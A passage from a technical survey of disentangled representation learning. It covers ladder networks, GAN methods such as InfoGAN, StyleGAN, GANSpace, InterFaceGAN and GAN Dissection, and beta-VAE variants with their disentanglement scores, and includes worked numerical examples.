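where both μ and v depend on the layer above. The value μ is what the unit should be according to that layer, and v is how much weight to give the noisy reading. Suppose the layer above indicates that a unit should be near 3, and the reading is 2. With v = 0.8, the estimate is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. If the layer above implies that the unit varies very little around 3, with a variance of 0.0625, the best v falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2 and the estimate rises to 2.8. The upper layer improves the estimate without having to store the unit's exact value, which comes in from the side.

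### Why sideways connections free the upper layers

Valpola demonstrated the effect on artificial data with known latent variables. He generated 10,000 samples from 15 independent sources and mixed them into 15 observed values, each a different weighted sum of the sources. Ten of the sources were non-Gaussian. A linear method can recover independent non-Gaussian sources, up to their order and scale, but cannot separate independent Gaussian sources from one another.

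He trained an autoencoder with 11 hidden units to denoise the observations. To see whether a unit followed one source or a mixture, he computed its largest loading, which equals 1 if the unit follows a single source perfectly. With a sideways connection at the input layer, the loadings for the ten recoverable sources averaged 0.981. Without it, they averaged 0.619 after the same amount of training, close to the 0.613 typical of random weights. About 100 times as much training raised that average only to 0.870.

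The network without a sideways connection had to pass all its information through 11 hidden units. It therefore concentrated on the 11 directions in which the data varied most, much as principal component analysis would, and these did not line up with the sources. The sideways connection could carry the ordinary correlations between the observed numbers, which left the hidden units free to represent the sources.

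This simple problem had an easier solution. If Valpola first rescaled the data so that they varied equally in every direction, the plain autoencoder could recover the sources too. That solution did not work for his second demonstration, which used 16 sources in four groups of four. The variability of the sources within each group rose and fell together. The network had 16 units in its first hidden layer and ten in its second.

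The second layer learned to represent the volumes of the groups. A volume indicates how large the sources are likely to be but not their signs, so it helps only when the decoder combines it with the first layer's activations, by using it to set the multiplier v. Sideways connections gave the decoder access to both. Without them, the second layer would have needed to store the 16 activations as well as the volumes, and ten units were too few for that.

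### Learning digits from 100 labels

Rasmus and colleagues tested the full ladder network on MNIST, using 60,000 training images and varying how many were labelled. They treated the pixels as an unordered list, so the network could not use information about which pixels were neighbours. With 100 labels, ten for each digit, the ladder network misclassified 1.06 percent of the test images, compared with 21.74 percent for the same encoder without a decoder and 2.12 percent for the best earlier method. Adding the decoder reduced the error from 5.70 to 0.84 percent with 1,000 labels, and from 0.80 to 0.57 percent with all the labels.

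The figure for 100 labels is somewhat flattering, because Rasmus and colleagues chose the noise level and the weights λ using 10,000 further labelled digits, which they acknowledge would be impossible for someone who had only 100. The gain was also smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. With 4,000 labels, the error fell from 23.33 to 20.40 percent, though they tried only a simplified version with a denoising cost at the top layer alone.

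Because the ladder network has many parts, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, removed or replaced them one by one and tuned each variant separately. They again used MNIST, and the figures are test errors averaged over ten runs.

| Variant | 100 labels | All 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, no noise | 25.80% | 1.18% |
| Encoder only, with noise | 23.03% | 0.82% |
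| Full ladder network | 1.09% | 0.61% |
| Noise and denoising cost only at the input | 1.86% | 0.73% |
| The same, without sideways connections | 16.39% | 0.82% |

The last two rows differ only in the sideways connections, so comparing them is the fair way to judge those connections. With 100 labels, removing the connections raised the error from 1.86 to 16.39 percent. The noise and denoising costs in the hidden layers mattered much less, as the full network's error was only 0.77 percentage points lower than that of the version without them. With all the labels, most of the improvement over the plain encoder came from noise alone, and tuning set the denoising weights of all the hidden layers in the full network to zero.

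The error also depended on how the decoder combined its two signals, one from above and one from the side. The standard network could multiply them. With 100 labels, removing this product raised the error from 1.09 to 3.04 percent, and simply adding the signals raised it to 5.03 percent. The face model of Desjardins and colleagues needed products because identity and expression interact in the image. In a ladder network, multiplication lets an abstract feature change how the decoder uses a detail.

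### Separate factors or invariant features?

These error rates show that ladder networks need fewer labels, but a network can classify digits accurately without representing slant or thickness separately. The best evidence on what the upper layers contain comes from an earlier experiment without labels. In *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images*, Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola (2014) trained two-layer denoising autoencoders on 16 × 16 patches of photographs. They compared three designs with about a million parameters each: one without lateral connections, one that added the signals from above and from the side, and one that multiplied them.

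To measure invariance, they made sets of 16 shifted copies of an image and averaged each unit's activation within each set. The score is

γ = (variance of the set averages) / (variance of all activations).

A score of 1 means that shifting the image never changes the unit's activation. On patches from CIFAR-10, second-layer units averaged 0.84 with multiplicative sideways connections, 0.33 with additive ones and 0.30 with none. The inputs, which were the same for all three designs, scored 0.20. The multiplicative network had only 50 units in its second layer, compared with 589 in the network without sideways connections, but its units stayed highly invariant when the researchers enlarged the layer. Tests with rotated and rescaled images gave similar results.

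Some units ignored other properties as well as shifts. Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola traced the strongest connections of one first-layer unit that responded to a particular orientation, colour and fineness of detail. Of the several second-layer units it fed into, one was selective for colour and ignored orientation, while another was selective for orientation and ignored colour. A disentangled code should separate properties in this way. However, the researchers found this pair by following connections from a few units they had selected, and they did not report how common such pairs were.

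Ladder networks mainly produced invariant features. Like the score of Goodfellow and colleagues, γ cannot show whether any other unit records the shift by itself, and the design gives no reason to expect such a unit. The sideways connections preserve information about position for the decoder, but they carry it in whatever form the lower layers use, which may be thoroughly entangled. A ladder network can leave the factors in those layers, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to bring them all up to its top layer, where training could in principle separate them.

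Valpola's artificial sources are the clearest case of successful disentangling, but they also show how much the result depends on the data. In the first demonstration, the hidden units recovered individual sources because the distributions were not bell curves. In the second, the network separated the four groups cleanly, but each hidden unit still mixed the four sources within its group. At any given volume, those sources followed identical bell curves, so every rotated mixture of them would have produced the same statistics, and more training could not have helped the network recover the original sources.

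## Generative adversarial networks: InfoGAN, StyleGAN and GAN dissection

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce realistic images. Ian Goodfellow and others introduced the design in 2014. A GAN turns random numbers into an image, whereas a denoising autoencoder starts from an image. It normally has no encoder, so the features available for interpretation are the random inputs and the activations between input and image. Researchers can change any of these and see how the image changes.

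The generator G takes a list of random numbers z, called noise, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D receives either a training image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average is over real images x and the second over noise. For any given generator, the best discriminator outputs P_data(x)/(P_data(x) + P_G(x)), the share of the image's total probability that comes from the real data. An image that is three times as probable under the real data as under the generator gets 0.75. If the generator matched the data perfectly, every image would get 0.5.

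V does not depend on how the generator uses its inputs, so a single number in z may affect pose, lighting and hair at once. One way to get more meaningful features is to change the training so that some inputs must carry information that can be recovered from the image, as InfoGAN does. The beta-VAE also encourages disentanglement during training. The other way is to train the GAN as usual and then search the finished network for features that people recognise.

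### InfoGAN: building the features in

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c. An ordinary GAN could ignore c, so they added a reward for the mutual information between the code and the image x = G(z,c). Mutual information measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

I(c;x) = H(c) − H(c|x) = H(c) + E[log P(c|x)].

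H(c) is the uncertainty about the code c before seeing the image x, and H(c|x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. P(c|x), the probability that the code was c given that the generator produced x, is hard to compute because many combinations of code and noise might have produced the same image.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained a third network, Q, to guess the code from the image. For any image, replacing the true probabilities P with Q's guesses can only lower the average log probability:

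E[log P(c|x)] − E[log Q(c|x)] = KL(P‖Q) ≥ 0,

where both averages are over codes drawn from P(c|x). KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q's guesses are from the true probabilities, and it is never negative. Substituting Q for P gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(c;x) ≥ L = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c).

L is easy to estimate because the average no longer requires samples from P(c|x). Each sample requires only drawing a code, generating an image from it and computing that code's probability under Q.

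For a code with ten equally likely categories, H(c) = log 10 ≈ 2.30. If Q always gives each category a probability of 0.1, then L = −2.30 + 2.30 = 0. If it always gives the correct category a probability of 0.8, then L = −0.22 + 2.30 = 2.08. If that probability is always 1, L reaches its maximum of 2.30.

Each network has its own objective:

- The discriminator D maximises V, which means telling real images from generated ones.
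- The guessing network Q maximises L, which means recovering the code from the image.
- The generator G minimises V − λL. It has to produce images that pass as real and also reveal their codes, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Q usually shared all but its last layers with the discriminator, so it added little to the cost of training.

For MNIST's handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one ten-way code, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. In a test with the ten-way code alone, L quickly rose to about 2.30. When they trained Q alongside an ordinary GAN without rewarding the generator, the images carried little information about the code. In the full model, changing the ten-way code usually changed which digit appeared. One continuous code controlled the slant and the other the width, and both still worked at −2 and 2, outside the range used in training.

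The ten-way code could also classify digits with an error of 5 percent, although training used no labels. But nothing in the network indicated which digit each category represented. People had to match each category to a digit before they could calculate the error rate, and they named the slant and width codes by looking at latent traversals.

The objective does not favour digit classes either. Suppose one category produced thick sevens and thin twos, and another produced thin sevens and thick twos. Q could tell these categories apart just as reliably, so L would be just as high. Digit type is presumably an easier division for the networks to learn. Chen and colleagues also helped by specifying ten equally likely categories. This choice provides no labels, but it is an inductive bias that suits a collection of ten digits in roughly equal numbers.

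InfoGAN also found codes for pose, lighting and face width in rendered 3D faces, and for glasses, hairstyle and emotion in CelebA's celebrity photographs. This went well beyond the Boltzmann machine for faces by Desjardins and colleagues, the only earlier unsupervised disentangling method that Chen and colleagues knew of. The paper presented its results as pictures and did not score how well the factors were separated. For the 3D faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues ran training five times and published the examples that most resembled earlier supervised results. They also used different training settings for most of these factors, so these pictures do not show that one network separated all the factors at once.

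### StyleGAN's second latent space

StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company Nvidia, is not rewarded for disentangling features during training, but its design gives researchers a better place to look for them. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, first passed the noise, z, through a separate mapping network. This network has eight layers and turns the 512 numbers of z into another 512 numbers, w, which are then used to generate the image. The spaces of possible z and w are called Z and W.

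The image starts as a small grid of learned constants, which is the same every time, and grows through 18 convolutional layers. At each layer, w controls the strength of every feature map, which is the grid of activations that one convolutional unit produces across the image. The layer first rescales the map to mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a scale and an offset calculated from w:

new activation = scale × (activation − mean)/(standard deviation) + offset.

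The rescaling removes the previous layer's settings, so each set of scales and offsets, called a style, mainly affects one layer. Karras and colleagues tested this by combining styles from two faces. Styles for the coarsest layers carried over pose, face shape and glasses. Those for the middle layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those for the finest layers mostly changed the colours. Separate random inputs at each layer controlled details such as the placement of individual hairs.

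Karras and colleagues argue that Z has to be tangled whenever the training data lack some combination of factors. Suppose a collection of portraits contains no long-haired men. If one direction in Z controlled masculinity and another hair length, the region where both were high would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to recognise these as fake. The generator cannot leave that region unused, because z follows a fixed distribution. It has to change the mapping so that the region produces something else, and moving in a given direction then affects different attributes in different parts of Z.

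The values of w do not have to follow a preset distribution, so the mapping network can leave the region for long-haired men almost empty and still keep the directions for masculinity and hair length straight. The problem of rare combinations does not arise in artificial datasets such as dSprites, which contain every combination equally often.

Karras and colleagues compared the two spaces using two measures that need no encoder. Path length uses a model of human perception to measure how abruptly the image changes during a tiny step between two codes. Separability measures how well a flat boundary in the space divides images with an attribute from those without it, across 40 attributes labelled by classifiers. Lower scores are better for both, and a perfect separability score is 1. "Traditional" generators feed their input only into the first layer.

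| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The second and third rows describe the same network, in which W is far less tangled than Z, but much of that gap exists because adding a mapping network made Z worse. The separability score improved only from 10.78 in a traditional generator without a mapping network to 6.52 in W. Karras and colleagues also found that path lengths rose slowly late in training while the images were still improving, so better images came with a somewhat more tangled code.

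Neither measure requires an attribute to have its own coordinate in w. Like a linear probe, a flat boundary can depend on all 512 coordinates, so researchers still had to find the useful directions.

### Finding directions with and without labels

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis to look for directions. They sampled a million values of w from a trained StyleGAN and computed the principal components of these samples. Adding a multiple of a component to w edits the image. BigGAN, another image generator, has no W space, so they computed the components from the activations of an early layer and used regression to find the directions in z that best matched them.

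This takes about two minutes for StyleGAN on a good desktop computer and needs no labels. The human work is mostly moving a slider for each component, looking at the images and choosing a name. In a model of cats, randomising the first eight components while fixing the other 504 changed the pose and camera angle but largely preserved the cat's appearance. Eight randomly chosen directions had no such distinctive effect.

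Some components still mixed several concepts. In the face model, the first component controlled apparent gender fairly cleanly, but the second changed both gender and head rotation. Applying the second only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Restricting the layers did not always help. Making a car look "sportier" tended to put it on an open road, and making it look more like a "family" car tended to put it in woods or city streets, which Härkönen and colleagues plausibly attribute to how car advertisements are photographed. Some edits worked on only some faces. The "wrinkles" direction aged adults but barely affected children, and the lipstick direction did little to men's faces.

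The components were almost statistically independent. Each had an entropy of 6.9 to 8.7 bits, and any two shared at most 0.3 bits of information. Yet one mixed gender with rotation. Near-independence is weak evidence of disentanglement here because the distributions looked close to Gaussian. As with Valpola's Gaussian sources, once such components are rescaled to equal variance, any rotated mixture of them is also nearly independent.

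The alternative is to decide which concepts to look for and find their directions from labels. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, did this for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and keep their latent codes.
2. Score each face for the attribute with a classifier trained on labelled photographs.
3. Take the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and use 70 percent of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of codes.
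4. Edit a face by moving its code at right angles to the boundary, from z to z + αn, where n is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength of the edit.

In Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, the boundaries correctly classified more than 95 percent of the remaining clear cases and more than 75 percent of the other 480,000 faces.

Moving a code along one attribute's direction could also change another attribute. When Shen and colleagues edited Progressive GAN faces to look older, the average age score rose by 0.50, but the gender score also moved 0.35 towards male. Age, gender and glasses were correlated in the training photographs, and the generated faces had nearly the same correlations.

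Their remedy was to subtract from the age direction whatever part of it lay along the gender direction:

n_new = n_age − (n_age·n_gender) n_gender.

For example, let n_age = (0.8, 0.6) and n_gender = (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, so subtracting 0.6 n_gender from n_age gives the new direction (0.8, 0). Moving along it leaves the second coordinate, which tracks gender, unchanged. In Shen and colleagues' published examples, the corrected edit aged faces with little change in apparent gender. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues later applied a similar correction to the weights of a Boltzmann machine to keep information about a label out of chosen units.

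In StyleGAN's W space, the age edit raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03, but it raised the glasses score by 0.20. Subtracting out the glasses direction could not fix this, because the age and glasses directions were already almost perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can therefore still have overlapping effects on the image, perhaps because the boundaries that separate the attributes are not really flat. The scores also came from an attribute classifier, and if it tended to confuse two attributes, that could affect both the choice of direction and the measurement.

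GANSpace can reveal controls that nobody thought to look for, but a person must then recognise and name them. InterFaceGAN finds directions for attributes named in advance, but it can find only attributes for which a classifier exists.

### GAN dissection: matching units to objects

Directions in Z or W affect the whole image. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked instead at units inside the generator, adapting a method for dissecting image classifiers. They studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms.

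To label a unit, they enlarged its feature map to the size of the generated image and marked the region where its activation exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation model, trained on labelled photographs, marked which pixels belonged to each kind of object. They then compared the two regions by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region).

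Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, trees cover 300, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The union contains 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. GAN Dissection combined overlaps from many images to compute each score, and labelled each unit with the object it matched best. A unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many shapes and colours, and one in the living-room generator scored 0.29 for sofas.

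Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept when the IoU exceeded 0.05 and the unit's region classified more than 75 percent of pixels correctly. The IoU cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach 0.05 when they share less than a tenth of their area. The researchers therefore checked the labels against people's descriptions of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the annotators used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate.

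Some of the disagreements arose because the annotators and the program used different samples. Annotators labelled one unit "sofa" from its top 20 images, while the program labelled it "ceiling" from 1,000. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same risk with top sentences in BERT. Another unit responded to the white bars above and below widescreen pictures, but the segmentation model had no label for these bars.

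Many units could match the same kind of object. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of the living-room generator, 65 matched sofas. Units that matched objects appeared mostly in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the late layers mainly matched materials, edges and colours.

### Removing trees and adding doors

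A unit's activation may overlap with trees in the picture without contributing to them. To test this, Bau and colleagues removed units by setting their activations to zero, and inserted them by setting the activations at chosen positions to a high value typical of the object. They measured the causal effect of a set of units as the amount of the object in the picture with the units forced on, minus the amount with them forced off. Because objects usually depended on several units, the team searched for sets of 20 with large effects.

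Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that removing 20 tree units from the church generator erased more than half of the tree pixels. Other objects stayed intact, and the generator filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone. The tree units pass both parts of the test that Ronge and colleagues borrowed from Freiesleben, because they are active where trees appear and changing them changes the trees. But many tree pixels remained, so the 20 units were not the network's only means of drawing trees.

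Removal worked less well for some other objects. In conference rooms, removing 20 units eliminated most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator has little ability to leave out objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. Alternatively, more units may help to draw such objects, so removing 20 would not be enough.

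To insert doors into church scenes, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a single position. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, angle and style suited the wall, especially where there had been a window or bricks. It failed to produce one in the sky or on a tree. Where a door appeared, the change grew as it passed through later layers, while elsewhere it had a smaller effect on those layers. They could not explain how the network suppressed it.

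"Door" is thus a reasonable name for these units, but their effect depends on the surroundings. A unit can also be inactive when its object is present. In a kitchen generator, one window unit identified images with large windows 78.2 percent of the time, but it was inactive in some images that had windows.

Bau and colleagues also used dissection to improve generated images. They spent about ten minutes finding 20 units that were active on visible flaws, then removed them. On images that had strongly activated these units, this reduced a standard measure of distance from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4 percent of comparisons. The units did not need to match any concept other than a visible flaw.

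### Controllable generation in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images, although *LCIP* (2026) notes that GANs are still much more efficient. Diffusion models produce better images but are harder to control in one respect, because their latent directions, according to *LatentGandr* (2026), match meaningful changes less closely than those of GANs do.

*SliderSpace* (2025) addresses this with an approach similar to GANSpace's. Given one text prompt, such as "toy", it breaks down the variety of images a diffusion model produces into several directions, which users can adjust and combine as sliders. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used SliderSpace rather than GANSpace to study the visual expectations of multimodal language models, because the study needed axes with clear names and many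 GANSpace directions are still entangled.

A StyleGAN can also supply the editing controls for a diffusion model that generates the image. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the scales that StyleGAN applies to individual feature maps, which often control one local property each. An existing method groups scales with similar visible effects, and a vision-language model or a person then keeps the groups whose effects look meaningful. To learn how to transfer an edit, the system encodes a real photograph as a StyleGAN code and generates two images from it, a reconstruction and a version with one scale changed. The diffusion network processes both images, and the difference between its internal activations for the two represents the edit.

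The plain reconstruction is needed because StyleGAN rarely reproduces a photograph exactly, so comparing the edited image with the photograph would mix the edit with reconstruction errors. Sun and colleagues also keep the overall size of the diffusion network's activations constant, because altering it can cause visible flaws. Simply adding a perpendicular change of length 0.5 to an activation vector of length 1, for example, would increase its length to about 1.12. A single additional network learns to predict the right change for any of the chosen controls, so new photographs do not need an edited example. On several datasets, the system achieved better image quality than the methods they compared it with and preserved other properties better.

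Other researchers still build the separation in during training. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, mix parts of the codes of different images and train the network so that each mixture decodes to a realistic picture whose contents match the mixed code. The mixing rule determines what the parts represent. A rule for attributes swaps one version for another, because a face has only one nose, for example. Several objects can share a scene, so a rule for objects can combine any subset of them. Changing the rule lets the same network and training objectives separate attributes, objects or both, but someone still has to choose a rule that suits the data.

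## The beta-VAE and how disentanglement is scored

A variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in 2013, is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a range of plausible codes for each picture instead of a single code. The beta-VAE, from 2017, puts a heavier penalty on the code. It and its descendants soon became the leading methods for disentangling without labels. Its inventors tested it on dSprites, a dataset whose true factors are known, so they could score disentanglement instead of judging it by eye. Researchers later proposed several rival scores, which often disagree.

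### The penalty on each dimension

For a picture x, the encoder gives each latent dimension a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A training step goes as follows:

1. Encode the picture to get a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension.
2. Draw a code z at random from the bell curves they describe.
3. Decode z and compare the result with the original picture.
4. Adjust both networks to raise the objective

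L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder makes the original picture probable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for this picture, q(z|x), and a fixed distribution p(z) called the prior. The usual prior is an independent bell curve for each dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty for one dimension is then

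½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

Suppose a dimension has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. Its penalty is ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 3.8 nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The penalty is high because the mean is far from 0 and the small standard deviation makes the code precise. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture has no penalty, but it contains only noise. The dimension is therefore worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.8 nats. Otherwise training shuts it down by moving its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and the decoder learns to ignore it.

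Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a number β:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the penalty for the same dimension is 15.2 instead of 3.8. The researchers derived this objective by seeking the best reconstruction that keeps the divergence below a limit, and β measures how strongly that limit constrains the reconstruction. They hypothesised that when the code has little capacity and the prior's dimensions are independent, the most efficient code would give each independent factor its own dimension.

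A heavier penalty also makes reconstructions blurrier, and the code may lose factors that change only a few pixels. If β is so high that the code has too little capacity for all the factors, the network has to mix them again. The best value is therefore somewhere in the middle and depends on the data and the network. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for dSprites, 5 for rendered chairs and 250 for CelebA's celebrity photographs.

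### Splitting the penalty into three parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out which part of the penalty does the disentangling. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and q(zⱼ) the distribution of dimension j alone. For picture number n,

log[q(z|n)/p(z)] = log[q(z|n)/q(z)] + log[q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] + Σ log[q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

The extra terms on the right cancel, because the prior is a product of separate priors for the dimensions. Averaging over pictures and codes turns the three logarithms into three quantities, none of which can be negative:

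- The mutual information between code and picture measures how much the code reveals about which picture it came from.
- The total correlation measures how far the dimensions are from being statistically independent. For two dimensions that follow a joint bell curve with correlation 0.8, it is −½ log(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats. For independent dimensions it is 0.
- The dimension-wise divergence measures how far each dimension, taken alone, departs from its prior.

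The beta-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. This explains the blur, because the decoder needs the information that the first part penalises. For example, telling dSprites' six sizes apart without error takes at least log 6 ≈ 1.8 nats, which adds at least 7.2 to the loss when β is 4.

The beta-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts at their ordinary weight. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed FactorVAE, which subtracts γ times the total correlation from the VAE objective. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ.

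They differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every picture in the dataset. Chen and colleagues approximate q(z) from the small batch of pictures in each training step. Kim and Mnih shuffle each dimension separately across a batch of codes, which makes the dimensions nearly independent, and then train a discriminator to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones. If the discriminator gives an original code a probability D of being original, that code adds log[D/(1 − D)] to the estimate, so a probability of 0.75 adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 and a probability of 0.5 adds nothing. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

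On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's own scale, compared with 0.73 for the beta-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues found a better trade-off when they raised only the weight on total correlation. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most. But about half of their beta-TCVAE runs could still perform poorly. A 2019 comparison of some 12,000 models found that the random starting point often mattered more than the choice of method.

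Low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. A code that ignores the picture and contains only noise has a total correlation of zero. Independence also does not determine the axes, because if the codes follow the prior, rotating them leaves their dimensions just as independent, as with Valpola's Gaussian sources. Independence alone therefore cannot explain why a beta-VAE so often gives horizontal position its own dimension.

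### Why the axes line up

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a simplification in the encoder. Rotating every code would not change the reconstructions if the decoder undid the rotation first. It would not change the penalty either if the encoder could output any Gaussian distribution, because the prior is the same in every direction. In practice, the encoder outputs a standard deviation for each dimension but no correlations between dimensions. Its covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, and the noise around a code can stretch along the axes but not at an angle to them. The title says "by accident" because researchers presumably adopted this form for ease of computation.

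An example with two latent variables, x and y, shows why the restriction matters. Suppose the decoder outputs the three numbers 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code then adds an expected squared error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²,

because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The penalty on the code makes precision expensive, so the fair comparison fixes the total precision, say at σₓσᵧ = 0.01. The best strategy is to make x more precise than y, since errors in x do more damage, and this reduces the error to 2√(50 × 3) × 0.01 ≈ 0.245.

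If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder compensate, the weights 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to 0.524. The code contains the same information with the same total precision, but the error has more than doubled. At the best rotation, the error is 0.232 and the two latent variables change the output in exactly perpendicular directions.

More generally, the lowest error depends on the product of the sizes of the latent variables' effects on the output. Rotating the code does not change the area that two effects span, and for a given area the product is smallest when the effects are perpendicular. The noise therefore pushes the decoder towards perpendicular effects, similar to the perpendicular directions in principal component analysis. For a nonlinear decoder, the argument applies to small changes around each picture. The effects must also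 differ in strength, because if two perpendicular effects were equally strong, every rotation of them would give the same error.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by training a beta-VAE whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix, so that its noise could stretch in any direction. The disentanglement score below is an adapted form of the mutual information gap, defined later in this section. The second measure is how far the decoder's effects are from perpendicular.

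| Network on dSprites | Disentanglement (higher is better) | Distance from perpendicular (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

The network with the full covariance matrix was still penalised towards an independent prior, yet it scored little better than a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that the penalty alone does not align the axes. Among repeated runs of the same beta-VAE, those with more nearly perpendicular effects also scored higher. In a later experiment on dSprites, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) found that perpendicularity and disentanglement both broadly increased with β when the encoder was diagonal.

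Perpendicular effects match the true factors only if the factors change the picture in roughly perpendicular ways, which nothing guarantees. Rolínek and colleagues also note that their mechanism does not directly encourage independence, so they were not surprised that FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE benefited from adding a term that does. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) combines the two explanations: disentangling requires both independence across the whole dataset, which the prior encourages, and perpendicular effects around each picture, which the diagonal encoder encourages.

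More recently, Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, directly rewarded perpendicular effects when training a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards exactly. On CelebA, up to 150 of its features reappeared when they repeated the training from different starting points. The count was at most 16 for tuned variants of the beta-VAE, 9 for flows trained to put the most important information in their first dimensions, and zero for ordinary flows. Features that reappear are easier to study, but they do not necessarily match human concepts, and Galperin and Köthe call their interpretations tentative.

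### Naming dimensions from latent traversals

Matthey and colleagues built dSprites as a "unit test" for disentangling, using the smallest steps between settings that still changed the pixels. Higgins and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with ten latent dimensions on these images. To interpret it, they plotted each dimension's average value against the known position, size and rotation, then ran a latent traversal of each dimension from −3 to 3.

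Higgins and colleagues named five dimensions: one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation. The two rotation dimensions resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. Their values repeated once per full turn for hearts, twice for ovals and four times for squares, matching each shape's symmetry. No dimension represented shape alone. In an ordinary VAE, every dimension except one for rotation mixed at least two factors. They noted that nothing guarantees that the learned dimensions will match factors people find intuitive, although they found such matches very common.

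Photographs have no recorded factors, so researchers had to name the learned dimensions from traversals alone. On CelebA, Higgins and colleagues found dimensions for head angle, hairstyle and skin colour. Another dimension changed an elderly man into a younger woman, and they described it as "age/gender", although people think of these as two concepts. Chen and colleagues listed 15 attributes that a beta-TCVAE had learned, but some shared a dimension. For example, moving one way along one dimension added a moustache, and moving the other way added glasses. Each one-sided traversal seems to control only one attribute, but the two attributes lie at opposite ends of the same dimension.

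A traversal also shows only what the decoder does with a dimension, not what makes the encoder change it. Suppose one latent dimension is z₁ = position and another is z₂ = size − position. The decoder can recover the size as z₁ + z₂, so varying z₂ alone changes only the size, and the traversal suggests that z₂ encodes size. But moving a heart to the right without resizing it also changes z₂, so reading z₂ as the heart's size would give the wrong answer whenever the heart moved. The plots against the true factors would reveal this problem, but they can be made only when those factors are known.

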